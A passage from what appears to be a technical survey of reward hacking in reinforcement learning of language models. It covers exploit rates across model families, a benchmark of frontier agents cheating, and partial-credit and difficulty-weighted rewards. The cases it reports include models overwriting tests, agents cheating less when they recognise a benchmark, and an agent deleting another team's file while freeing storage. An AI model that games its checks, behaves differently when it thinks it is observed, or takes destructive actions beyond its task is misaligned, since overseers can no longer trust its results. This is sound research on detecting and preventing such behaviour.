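Beigi and colleagues think the better reward suppressed the behaviour without removing the underlying capability. But the remaining 3 percent may explain much of the rebound, because words with similar starting rates in the keyword runs spread at least as quickly without any stored understanding. In either case, a low exploitation rate after a repair doesn't mean the model has returned to its original state, and reusing the repaired model in another flawed environment carries a risk that using a fresh one may not.

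The link between explaining exploits and using them is at least partly causal. When Beigi and colleagues removed the internal signals associated with the three abilities, exploitation fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without a test program fell only from 61 to 59 percent. They don't recommend removing these signals as a remedy, because some of the former exploits became failures.

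### Model families do not have fixed rates

The evidence doesn't show that any family of models is consistently safer to train on a flawed score. Llama-3.1-8B resisted the loophole in *Countdown-Code* even after the warm-up, and EleutherAI found that Llama models were much worse than Qwen models at identifying exploits when asked. But in the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama exploited the tests 48 percent of the time, and untuned Llama, Qwen and OLMo models of similar size all ended between 45 and 50 percent. Qwen 3 barely learned to exploit EleutherAI's checkers, yet Qwen3-8B exploited the number puzzle's loophole almost constantly after seeing a few bad examples.

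Model size also only partly explains which models exploit a flawed score. Under the flawed contest tests, exploitation rose with size, reaching 8 percent in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. Very small models may lack the skill to exploit code tests, although even smaller ones easily exploited the format rules described earlier. But in *Countdown-Code*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated without any warm-up, while the 7-billion-parameter version needed a warm-up before it cheated.

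What a model has already learned to do unprompted seems to predict exploitation of a flawed score better than the model's family or size does. A small amount of fine-tuning data can change this behavior, so a developer needs to measure it on the actual starting model in the actual environment.

### The newest models

Companies rarely publish the environments in which they train their leading models. Outsiders can test the finished models for cheating, but can't tell whether a low rate comes from better rewards, cleaner data or something else.

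The largest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

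| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, and the four open-weight models ranged from 16.6 to 44.1 percent. Small differences mean little, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

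The fall in the rate from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark suggests real progress. These rates are harder to compare with earlier reports because the tasks differ so much. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluator METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one coding benchmark. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not acknowledge it when asked.

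Newer models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a different benchmark, still in development. Average cheating rates were about 10 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, well above their rates in Gray Swan's tests. In one environment, adding a sentence that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence lowered the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

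These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate on a recognisable benchmark could understate how often a model cheats in ordinary use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which helps keep them out of training data but doesn't stop a model from guessing it is being tested. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a coding task that was not designed as a trap, after peralice raised the target score to make it hard to reach honestly.

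## Partial credit compared with all-or-nothing rewards

A model trained to write code will sometimes produce a program that passes only some of its tests. A binary reward gives that program nothing, while a graded reward gives it partial credit. Partial credit lets the model learn from hard problems, but it also rewards programs that don't work.

### Why designers grade rewards

As *VeriGate* (2026) notes, the chance that a group's rollouts all pass or all fail, and so give no gradient under a binary reward, is

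p^G + (1 − p)^G,

where p is the policy's chance of success on the problem and G is the number of rollouts in the group. With 16 rollouts, a policy that succeeds half the time almost never produces such a group. At a success rate of 10 percent, 19 percent of groups are wasted, and at 1 percent, 85 percent are. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trained a model on contest problems with a binary reward, 60 to 70 percent of its groups typically gave no gradient.

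*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the starting policy almost never succeeds and there may never be anything for training to reinforce. Partial credit is meant to reward such a policy for a series of smaller steps.

For code, the usual graded reward is the share of tests passed. Suppose problem x has K tests, and let s_k(y) be 1 if program y passes test k and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is

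r(x, y) = [s₁(y) + s₂(y) + … + s_K(y)] / K.

The pass-rate reward is r itself. The binary reward is 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise.

Both rewards give their highest score to a program that passes every test, but they can rank weaker policies in opposite orders. One policy might pass 84 percent of the tests on every problem, while another fully solves half the problems and passes no tests on the rest. The pass-rate reward gives them 0.84 and 0.5 respectively, while the binary reward gives them 0 and 0.5. If the designer wants working programs, this reversal makes the pass rate hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

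Other designs fall between the two. *RefineRL* (2026) counts the tests a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total and squares the result, so a program that passes eight of ten tests before failing one earns 0.64. This makes later tests worth more than earlier ones, but the score depends on the order of the tests.

### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues, whose code-training setup served as the standard example earlier, tested whether the extra signal from partial credit helps. They trained three base models on 3,521 programming problems, changing only the reward. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They trained all three models with GRPO, and also trained one with RLOO to check that the result didn't depend on how GRPO scales advantages.

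They tested the trained models on 403 new problems. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that one sampled program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
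| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit made no real difference to pass@1 in three of the four pairs and lowered it by 2.2 points in the other. It lowered pass@16 by about two points in all four. Li and colleagues conclude only that partial credit doesn't reliably help, which is sensible because each gap is small. In the first pair, the binary run alone solved 15 test problems, and the pass-rate run alone solved 8. That split could easily be chance, and the four pairs share the same test problems.

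Partial credit sped up early learning in the first pair of runs, but the lead disappeared as training went on. The early lead was also much smaller under RLOO, perhaps because RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation. By the end, the two GRPO runs agreed on 97 percent of the training problems, so partial credit had not helped the model solve a new set of harder problems.

They also tried two refinements on the first model with GRPO:

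- **Harder tests count for more.** Three models, including the original version of the one being trained, attempted each problem, and the tests they failed most often received more weight. This run reached 40.4 percent on pass@1 and 55.3 percent on pass@16.
- **Partial credit first, then none.** Training used the pass rate for 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. This run reached 40.6 and 57.8 percent.

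Neither improved meaningfully on the plain binary reward. In the second case, switching to the binary reward brought pass@16 back to the binary level, so the loss in pass@16, if it is real, seems to come from keeping partial credit to the end. The weighting of tests only approximates a scheme from Xiaomi, which has not published all the details.

### Where partial credit pushes the policy

Many programs passed some of their tests but not all. Among groups that produced a gradient, 77.5 percent contained at least three different scores, and 47.2 percent of the programs in them scored strictly between 0 and 1. The result therefore can't be explained by the pass rate being almost binary in practice.

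Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and did the following for each of 392 problems:

1. They sampled a group of 16 programs, none of which passed every test.
2. They obtained a correct program for the same problem from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.
3. They computed the GRPO advantages of the 16 failed programs from their pass rates.
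4. They made one small update to the model with those advantages.
5. They measured how much the update changed the log-probability of the correct program.

If partial credit leads towards full solutions, it should make the correct program more likely, but on most problems that program's probability barely changed. When a reworded version of the correct program was added to the group, the probability clearly increased under either reward.

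That comparison somewhat favours the groups with a correct program, because reinforcing a reworded program also raises the probability of the original. The test also tracks only one correct program per problem, so it could miss a policy moving towards a different one. But the near-zero movement fits the final results, and further tests suggest a reason for it. Li and colleagues repeated the update with one program at a time on 20 random problems. In many groups, some programs made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled.

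#### Promising and unproductive failures

To find out why, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one. They classed a failure as promising if it was close to the correct program and a small fix might repair it. They classed a failure as unproductive if it used the wrong algorithm, ran too slowly or relied on guesses that happened to suit the tests.

Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both promising and unproductive programs. In 116 of those 318 (36.5 percent), the best unproductive program passed more tests than the best promising one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57 percent), at least one unproductive program had a positive advantage while at least one promising program had a negative one, so training on these groups reinforces some unproductive programs and discourages some promising ones.

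The first finding is more robust than the second. With seven other combinations of judge and instructions, the best unproductive program came out ahead in 29 to 37 percent of mixed groups. The rate of opposing advantages was only 21.5 to 42 percent, so the original 57 percent is the highest of the eight estimates. Both figures depend on a judge's opinion of what counts as promising, whereas the updates in the five-step test were measured directly.

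One of their examples is a problem that gives a grid of integers and asks for a new grid, where each entry is the remainder when the product of all the other numbers is divided by 12345. One program used brute force, dividing very large integers, and passed 84 percent of the tests before it ran out of time. It can't be sped up by keeping only remainders, because dividing a remainder doesn't generally give the right answer, so it needs a different algorithm. Another program in the group was closer to the correct solution but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward made the brute-force program more likely and the more useful one less likely.

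The brute-force program is a real attempt at the problem and gives correct answers on smaller grids, so this isn't quite reward hacking. But its pass rate overstates how close it is to a full solution.

### Credit for printing anything

Partial credit is easier to exploit when it rewards steps that don't require solving any part of the problem. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) designed a score for contest problems, where a program must read its input and print an answer in an exact format. In their benchmark runs, about 60 percent of failed programs printed the wrong output and about 25 percent printed nothing. They wanted the reward to distinguish a program missing a print statement from one that doesn't parse.

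| What the program achieves | Score |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0 |
| Valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 · k/T |

A program that ignores the problem and prints "0" earns 0.6, even if it passes no tests. If the correct answer is "YES" for half the tests and "NO" for the other half, a program that always prints "YES" earns 0.8, only 0.2 less than a complete solution.

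The table below applies this score to a group of four programs that all fail every test. Sijwali and Saha used a different training method, PPO, which estimates its baseline with a second model instead of a group, but the incentive is the same.

| Program | Staged score | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right method, missing bracket | 0 | −1.34 | −0.40 |
| Right method, crashes | 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.13 |
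| Right method, never prints the answer | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Prints "0" and does nothing else | 0.6 | 1.34 | 0.40 |

The four scores have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.224. A binary reward would give all four programs an advantage of zero. The staged score gives the largest positive advantage to the empty program and the most negative to a program that is missing a single character. A program that computed the right answer but printed it as "Result: 14" would score 0.6, the same as the empty program.

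Training on this score can still produce the behavior its designers intended. If a group contains two copies of a sound program and only one prints its answer, training reinforces the print statement. The risk arises because the empty program is much easier to write.

Sijwali and Saha don't report whether their model learned to print filler. They call their experiment a pilot, and they tested each model on only 20 prompts. The best version wrote valid syntax on 60 percent of them, up from 45 percent before reinforcement learning, while two other versions fell to 15 and 25 percent. The best version passed at least one test on only one prompt.

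Their average rewards can't settle the question either. The full reward gives 40 percent of its weight to a security check, which every program passed, and 60 percent to the functional score. If the functional score were the staged one, which gives at least 0.2 for valid syntax, then valid syntax on 60 percent of prompts would make the average at least 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.47. The paper reports 0.41, so that average must be based on a different functional score, perhaps the plain pass rate.

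*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) scores a complete failure at −10 and adds 0.1 for each expected message, such as "loaded data", that appears in the program's printed output. A program that printed those messages without doing the work would presumably earn the same credit.

#### Keeping failures below zero

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, trace the problem in such groups to the baseline. When a reward has several levels and the baseline is the group's mean, a failed rollout gets a positive advantage whenever it is less bad than the average failure. They replace the mean with

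baseline = max(minimum score for a correct answer, group mean).

If the minimum is 1, the four programs in the table get advantages of −1.0, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, so none of them is directly reinforced.

However, this removes less of the incentive than the signs suggest, because a fixed baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. Suppose the policy could write only the four programs, and all were equally likely. Pushing the empty program down least would raise its share by exactly as much as before, since probabilities have to add up to one. But a real model can write many other programs, and pushing down every failure may move some probability to better ones.

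Garg and colleagues tested the method on models that rate other models' answers. Models trained with it on code improved more on mathematics than those trained with ordinary GRPO, and models trained with it on mathematics improved more on code. This is evidence that the method improves generalisation, but the experiments did not test whether it prevents exploitation.

### A graded reward that worked

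*Beyond Binary* reports gains from VeRPO, a training method that gives partial credit. On Codeforces contest problems, Qwen3-8B reached a pass@1 of 40.4 percent with VeRPO, compared with 31.6 percent with GRPO and a binary reward. The model had up to four attempts per problem and saw the test results after each one. Over six benchmarks, the average gain was 3.1 points in this setting and 1.3 points with only one attempt.

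Wang and colleagues observe that most tests are easy. Before training, on 53 percent of the problems, the model's programs already passed over 90 percent of the tests more than 80 percent of the time. A plain pass rate therefore mostly measures how a program does on easy tests. Tests that every rollout passes do no harm, because they raise each score and the mean by the same amount. But easy tests that some rollouts fail can outweigh a few hard ones because there are more of them.

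VeRPO weights each test by exp(−2ρ), where ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, so rarely passed tests count for more. It then divides this weight by the approximate number of tests with a similar pass rate, so a hundred easy tests together count about as much as one easy test would.

Their example has 100 easy tests with ρ = 0.95 and 10 hard ones with ρ = 0.20. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

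| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| Weighted by difficulty and divided by number | 0.135 | 0.41 |

Weighting by difficulty alone narrows the gap but still ranks A first, and only the full correction favours B.

VeRPO also keeps a binary reward. It computes a separate advantage for passing every test, slightly reduced for each extra attempt, and adds it to the partial-credit advantage. It doesn't divide either advantage by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately and got these results on the Codeforces problems.

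| Partial credit used | Without the binary part | With the binary part |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% |
| Pass rate | 29.4% | 35.8% |
| Weighted by difficulty | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| Weighted by difficulty and divided by number | 37.6% | 40.4% |

With this table, the paper is easier to reconcile with Li and colleagues than its headline result suggests. The plain pass rate alone again did worse (29.4 percent) than ordinary GRPO with a binary reward (31.6 percent). VeRPO's binary part alone reached 34.7 percent, so roughly 3 of the 8.8 points gained come from changes unrelated to partial credit, and the other 6 or so come from the calibrated score.

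The results disagree on weighting by difficulty, which brought no gain in Li and colleagues' experiment. In VeRPO's experiment, this weighting alone added several points on Codeforces but scored slightly below ordinary GRPO on three of the other four benchmarks. One likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues fixed their weights in advance, whereas VeRPO recalculates them from the current group. The multiple attempts may also matter. Using VeRPO's weights in Li and colleagues' set-up would help to separate these explanations.

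If one program passes every test that another passes, and some more, no set of positive weights can rank it lower. So if the promising program in the grid example passed only some of the tests that the brute-force program passed, VeRPO would still rank the brute-force program higher.

#### Other tasks

Results outside single-program tasks are just as mixed. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained models to put the parts of a long document back in order. Credit for a partly correct order worked about as well as an exact-match reward on a Llama model and much better on a Qwen model. *FLARE* (2026) used a model to score the intermediate steps of coding agents, which beat a pass-or-fail reward on all four benchmarks.

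*ACE-SQL* (2026) found the opposite for a model that picks the database columns needed to answer a question. Rewarding only the exact set of columns improved its selections by 2.7 points, while a graded score improved them by 0.8 and made the complete system 1.5 points worse than before training. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that the model hacked the graded score with incomplete but reasonable-looking selections.

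The compute needed for partial credit can also change the comparison. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) covers 1,668 runs, including some that scored each reasoning step by sampling possible continuations from it. On one model, step scoring beat plain GRPO at an equal number of updates but ended 14.3 points behind when both used the same number of tokens, because the continuations took up 91 percent of its tokens. Pass rates avoid this problem because the tests have to run anyway. VeRPO's extra calculations took less than 0.02 percent of training time.

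### Whether sparse rewards are harder to exploit

A reward is *sparse* if most attempts earn nothing. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they "offer fewer degrees of freedom", but it doesn't cite an experiment for this. It also acknowledges that a sparse reward can reinforce a correct result reached for the wrong reasons.

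The argument holds for exploits that earn only partial credit. A binary reward gives nothing to a program that prints "0", or to one that gets 84 percent of the way by a method that can't go further. *COBALT* (2026) reports that in preliminary studies, models rewarded with the plain pass rate learned to keep producing partly correct programs over repeated attempts. Its developers switched to a score of 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing fewer and −0.1 for passing none. The new score still gives some credit for progress, but makes a full solution worth five times as much as a program that passes nearly every test.

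The argument doesn't apply to exploits that earn full marks. A program that tampers with its tests or stores the expected answers can score 1 under either reward. Several models in *Countdown-Code* learned to exploit an all-or-nothing test. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave a model 3 points for passing the tests and only 0.5 for code that compiles, and the model learned to overwrite the tests.

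An all-or-nothing reward can even strengthen an exploit that earns full marks. In a group with one such exploit and three honest programs that pass 40, 60 and 80 percent of the tests, only the exploit is rewarded.

| Reward | Scores | Exploit's GRPO advantage | Exploit's RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Pass rate | 1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.34 | 0.40 |

The pass rate also gives the best honest program a small positive advantage, while the binary reward discourages all three honest programs equally. The keyword runs are consistent with this: "silver" took over soonest when the visible score required every check to pass. Partial credit therefore adds easy exploits but can weaken difficult ones. Which effect matters more depends on what the checker accepts and how often the model can solve the task honestly.

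### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement-learning researchers faced the same choice long before language models, when they designed shaping rewards such as the targets in CoastRunners. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a 1999 paper of the same title, uses a bicycle as an example. The rider loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If every move in the right direction also earns 3 points, riding in a circle earns more points than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated rider earned points for heading towards the goal but lost none for heading away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

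The 1999 paper, by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, gives a condition that prevents this. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can express how promising that state looks. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ must then be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse also holds. In tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero.

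For example, suppose an agent starts in state A and can move to state B. From B it can go back to A or finish, which ends the task and earns 1 point. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. The table compares the extra reward required by the formula with a simpler bonus for reaching B.

| Move | Extra reward from the formula | Simple bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9 | +0.9 |
| B back to A | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
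| B to finish | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The agent can finish at the first opportunity or move back and forth for ever. Their total discounted rewards are:

| Policy | No extra reward | With the formula | With the simple bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B and finish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Move back and forth for ever | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |

With the simple bonus, the agent does best by never finishing, because it collects 0.9 on every other step and the discounted total approaches 0.9/(1 − 0.81). The formula subtracts that credit whenever the agent leaves B, so looping earns nothing.

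The same proof works for longer routes. In the sum of the discounted extra rewards along a route, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave only −Φ of the starting state. The expected total of every policy therefore shifts by the same constant, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states. This preserves the order of all policies, not only the best one, so the shaped reward is unhackable relative to the original reward.

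The 1999 paper also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. If a designer knows nothing about the task's other rewards or how its states change, only extra rewards of this form are guaranteed to preserve the optimum (apart from rescaling the whole reward). Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task.

#### What this means for partial credit

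The graded scores for code don't meet the condition, because a program keeps its partial credit, such as the 0.6 for printing something, when the task ends.

Taking back the partial credit would also remove its benefit. Suppose a designer gave credit for progress while the model wrote a program, then cancelled it at the end, as the potential-based formula requires. The total reward of every rollout for the same problem would shift by the same constant. When GRPO and RLOO score a whole output at once, they subtract the group's mean, so the constant would disappear and the advantages would be identical to those from the binary reward. A group with no full success would still give no gradient. Potential-based credit can help only if the training method assigns it to individual steps.

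The pass rate can fail the condition and still have the right optimum. A program that passes every test gets the highest possible score under both the pass rate and the all-or-nothing reward, so the two agree on the best policy whenever the model can solve every problem. They can disagree when the model can't solve them all, as with the policy that passes 84 percent of the tests on every problem.

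#### The same optimum, a different learned policy

Even when the optimum stays the same, extra reward can change what an agent learns in a limited time. In the two-state example with no extra reward, an agent has no reason to prefer B until it has finished once. With the formula, its first move to B earns 0.9. From B, finishing gives 1 − 1 = 0 and going back gives −1, so the agent can learn the better choice after trying each option once.

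*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) examines Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates the future reward for each action in each state. It compares an agent that receives the extra reward from potential-based shaping with one that doesn't but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates, and they behave identically under most common rules for choosing actions, so shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates.

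An agent's initial value estimates can greatly affect how quickly it learns. Wiewiora notes that if they are too low, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task, and that high initial estimates avoid this in a predictable environment. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that shifting the potential function up or down can make shaping more or less effective, even though the shift doesn't change how the function ranks states.

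These results concern agents that learn values for individual states, so they don't transfer directly to a language model trained with one advantage per program. But language model training also stops after a limited number of steps, and each update depends on the programs the current policy generates. If all of those programs fail, a binary reward doesn't change the policy, while a pass-rate reward moves it towards the failing programs that pass the most tests, even though both rewards would give a correct program the maximum score.

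## How task difficulty and difficulty weighting change the gradient

How often a binary reward gives no gradient depends on how hard the task is for the current policy. Difficulty can affect training through which tasks developers sample, whether they give larger rewards for hard tasks, and whether the algorithm rescales each group's scores before updating the policy. This rescaling can cancel the extra reward for hard tasks, and it also gives those tasks a weight that the developers did not choose.

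### Paying more for hard tasks

Suppose a designer multiplies the reward for a hard problem by 5, and one of four programs solves it. The scores change from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 5, 0, 0 and 0. The successful program is 3.75 above the mean instead of 0.75, but the standard deviation also grows fivefold, from 0.433 to 2.165.

| Difficulty factor | Standard deviation | GRPO advantage of the success | RLOO advantage of the success |
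|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.433 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.165 | 1.73 | 5.00 |

The difficulty factor has its full effect under RLOO and almost none under GRPO. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that zoom into very large images, gives a short general proof of the GRPO result. If every score r in a group becomes αr + β, with α > 0, the mean μ becomes αμ + β and the standard deviation σ becomes ασ, so the ratio (r − μ)/σ stays the same, even if α differs from task to task. Only the small constant ε in the denominator prevents exact cancellation. If ε is 0.0001, multiplying the reward by 5 moves the advantage from 1.7317 to 1.7320.

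A designer can make hard tasks count for more under GRPO by multiplying the advantage after it is divided by the group's standard deviation. Another option is to multiply the rewards and divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which preserves the ratio between tasks. If an experiment multiplies all of a task's rewards under ordinary GRPO and finds no change in hacking, it has not tested difficulty weighting, because the division cancels the multiplier.

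### Factors that vary within a group

A difficulty factor changes training if it affects some scores in a group more than others. Weighting unit tests by difficulty does this because programs in the same group pass different tests, but Li and colleagues found no gain from it.

The difficulty factor can also apply to only part of the reward. Suppose a correct program earns 1 point times the factor, and an irrelevant keyword always earns 0.1. In a group of four, one program is correct, one is wrong but contains the keyword, and two are wrong without it. The keyword gives the wrong program that contains it a GRPO advantage 0.24 higher than the other wrong programs when the factor is 1, but only 0.05 higher when the factor is 5, because the larger reward for correctness increases the standard deviation.

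If all four programs are wrong, however, the factor multiplies only zeros, and the group's gradient again comes entirely from the keyword. Extra reward for correct solutions therefore weakens the keyword's influence when the model can sometimes solve the task, but not when it can't solve the task at all.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that when rewards are divided by their group's standard deviation, the size of a side reward cancels out in groups where every attempt fails. The paper studied agents that rarely succeed at long tasks and added a small reward for predictions. Training collapsed with the division, but runs that differed only in omitting it were benign.

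Dropping groups that contain only failures can also prevent the collapse, but *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) describes how such a filter can fail. Many training programs discard a group if all its scores are equal. If the filter compares total scores, including the side reward, it keeps a group of four failures when only one contains the keyword, because their scores differ, so the filter needs to compare correctness alone.

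The same problem occurs in reverse on very easy tasks. In *ViRA*'s example, a group contains 12 correct answers, one of which receives a small penalty for an extra zoom. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.18, however small the penalty is.

### Models that write their own tasks

Normalisation doesn't cancel a difficulty bonus if the model can choose how hard its task is. Rollouts in which it chooses a harder task then score differently from the rest of their group, so training reinforces the choice itself.

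In *self-play*, one model (the proposer) writes tasks and another (the solver) attempts them. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), the proposer's reward is usually 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. This reward applies only to tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The proposer is meant to write tasks that teach the solver something, and the reward uses difficulty as a proxy for that.

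A proposer can raise that score without writing useful problems. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives long multiplication as a hypothetical example. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the proposer can write only multiplication problems and lengthen the numbers until the problems are as hard as it needs.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, documented a real case. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. The aim was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, and each round worked as follows:

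1. For each unsolved target, the proposer wrote a related theorem that was meant to be simpler.
2. The solver attempted every theorem eight times.
3. The proposer earned 1 − s for its theorem, or nothing if the solver never proved it or if it was among the easiest 30 percent.
4. A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scored the theorem for relevance and clarity, and this score multiplied the proposer's reward.

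Without the Guide, the proposer eventually wrote theorems with long conclusions that joined many alternatives with "or". More than 80 percent of its theorems had such a conclusion, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove far more of these theorems than of those written with the Guide, so it had more to train on, but it solved fewer targets. Bailey and colleagues estimated that the solver would eventually have solved 65.5 percent of the targets without the Guide, compared with 67.1 percent with it.

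That gap is small, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. A proposer that exploited the difficulty score was still more useful than one that received no training. The damage was greater when they removed the Guide and stopped showing the proposer the target theorems. The proposer then wrote many difficult problems, but the solver did no better on the targets than without self-play.

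Other projects add safeguards in advance. *J-Zero* (2026) warns that rewarding difficulty alone may produce near-duplicate or malformed tasks, so it adds a repetition penalty and a format check.

*CompassPlay* replaces the difficulty score with a reward for tasks that would move the solver's parameters in much the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. Compared with the difficulty reward, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 points on mathematics.

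In the theorem-proving runs, though, the new score removed one exploit but introduced another. The proposer could see the reference theorem and learned to copy it. By iteration 75, 96 percent of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies, many differing only in variable names. Under the difficulty reward, fewer than 1 percent were near-copies by iteration 40. Multiplying the new score by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

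### The weighting built into GRPO

GRPO weights tasks by difficulty even if the designer adds no factor. Let p be the policy's success rate on a task with a binary reward. The average score is p, so without the division the average gradient is ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. In a large group, the scores have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing every advantage by this number multiplies the task's gradient by

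1/√(p(1 − p)).

The multiplier is smallest at a success rate of one half and grows without limit as the rate approaches 0 or 1. The last two columns of the table show the size of the whole update if we treat success as a single yes-or-no decision, as in the simplified model of the keyword runs.

| Success rate | Multiplier | Update without division | Update with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
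| 20% or 80% | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 5% or 95% | 4.6 | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

Tasks of medium difficulty still produce the largest updates under either formula. Without the division, a task with a 50 percent success rate produces an update about five times as large as a task with a 5 percent rate. The division reduces that ratio to about 2.3.

The division also changes the training objective. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO maximises an increasing function of p rather than p itself. For large groups this function is 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is the multiplier above. Perfect success is still the best outcome for each task, but the trade-offs between tasks change. Raising one task's success rate from 1 to 5 percent adds as much to average accuracy as raising another's from 50 to 54 percent, but it adds about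 three times as much to GRPO's objective.

In practice, groups are too small for hard tasks to receive all this extra weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out the exact update for a group of any size. At a success rate of 5 percent, a group of eight rollouts gets on average 54 percent of the gradient that the large-group formula predicts. Getting 95 percent of the predicted gradient would take a group of 69.

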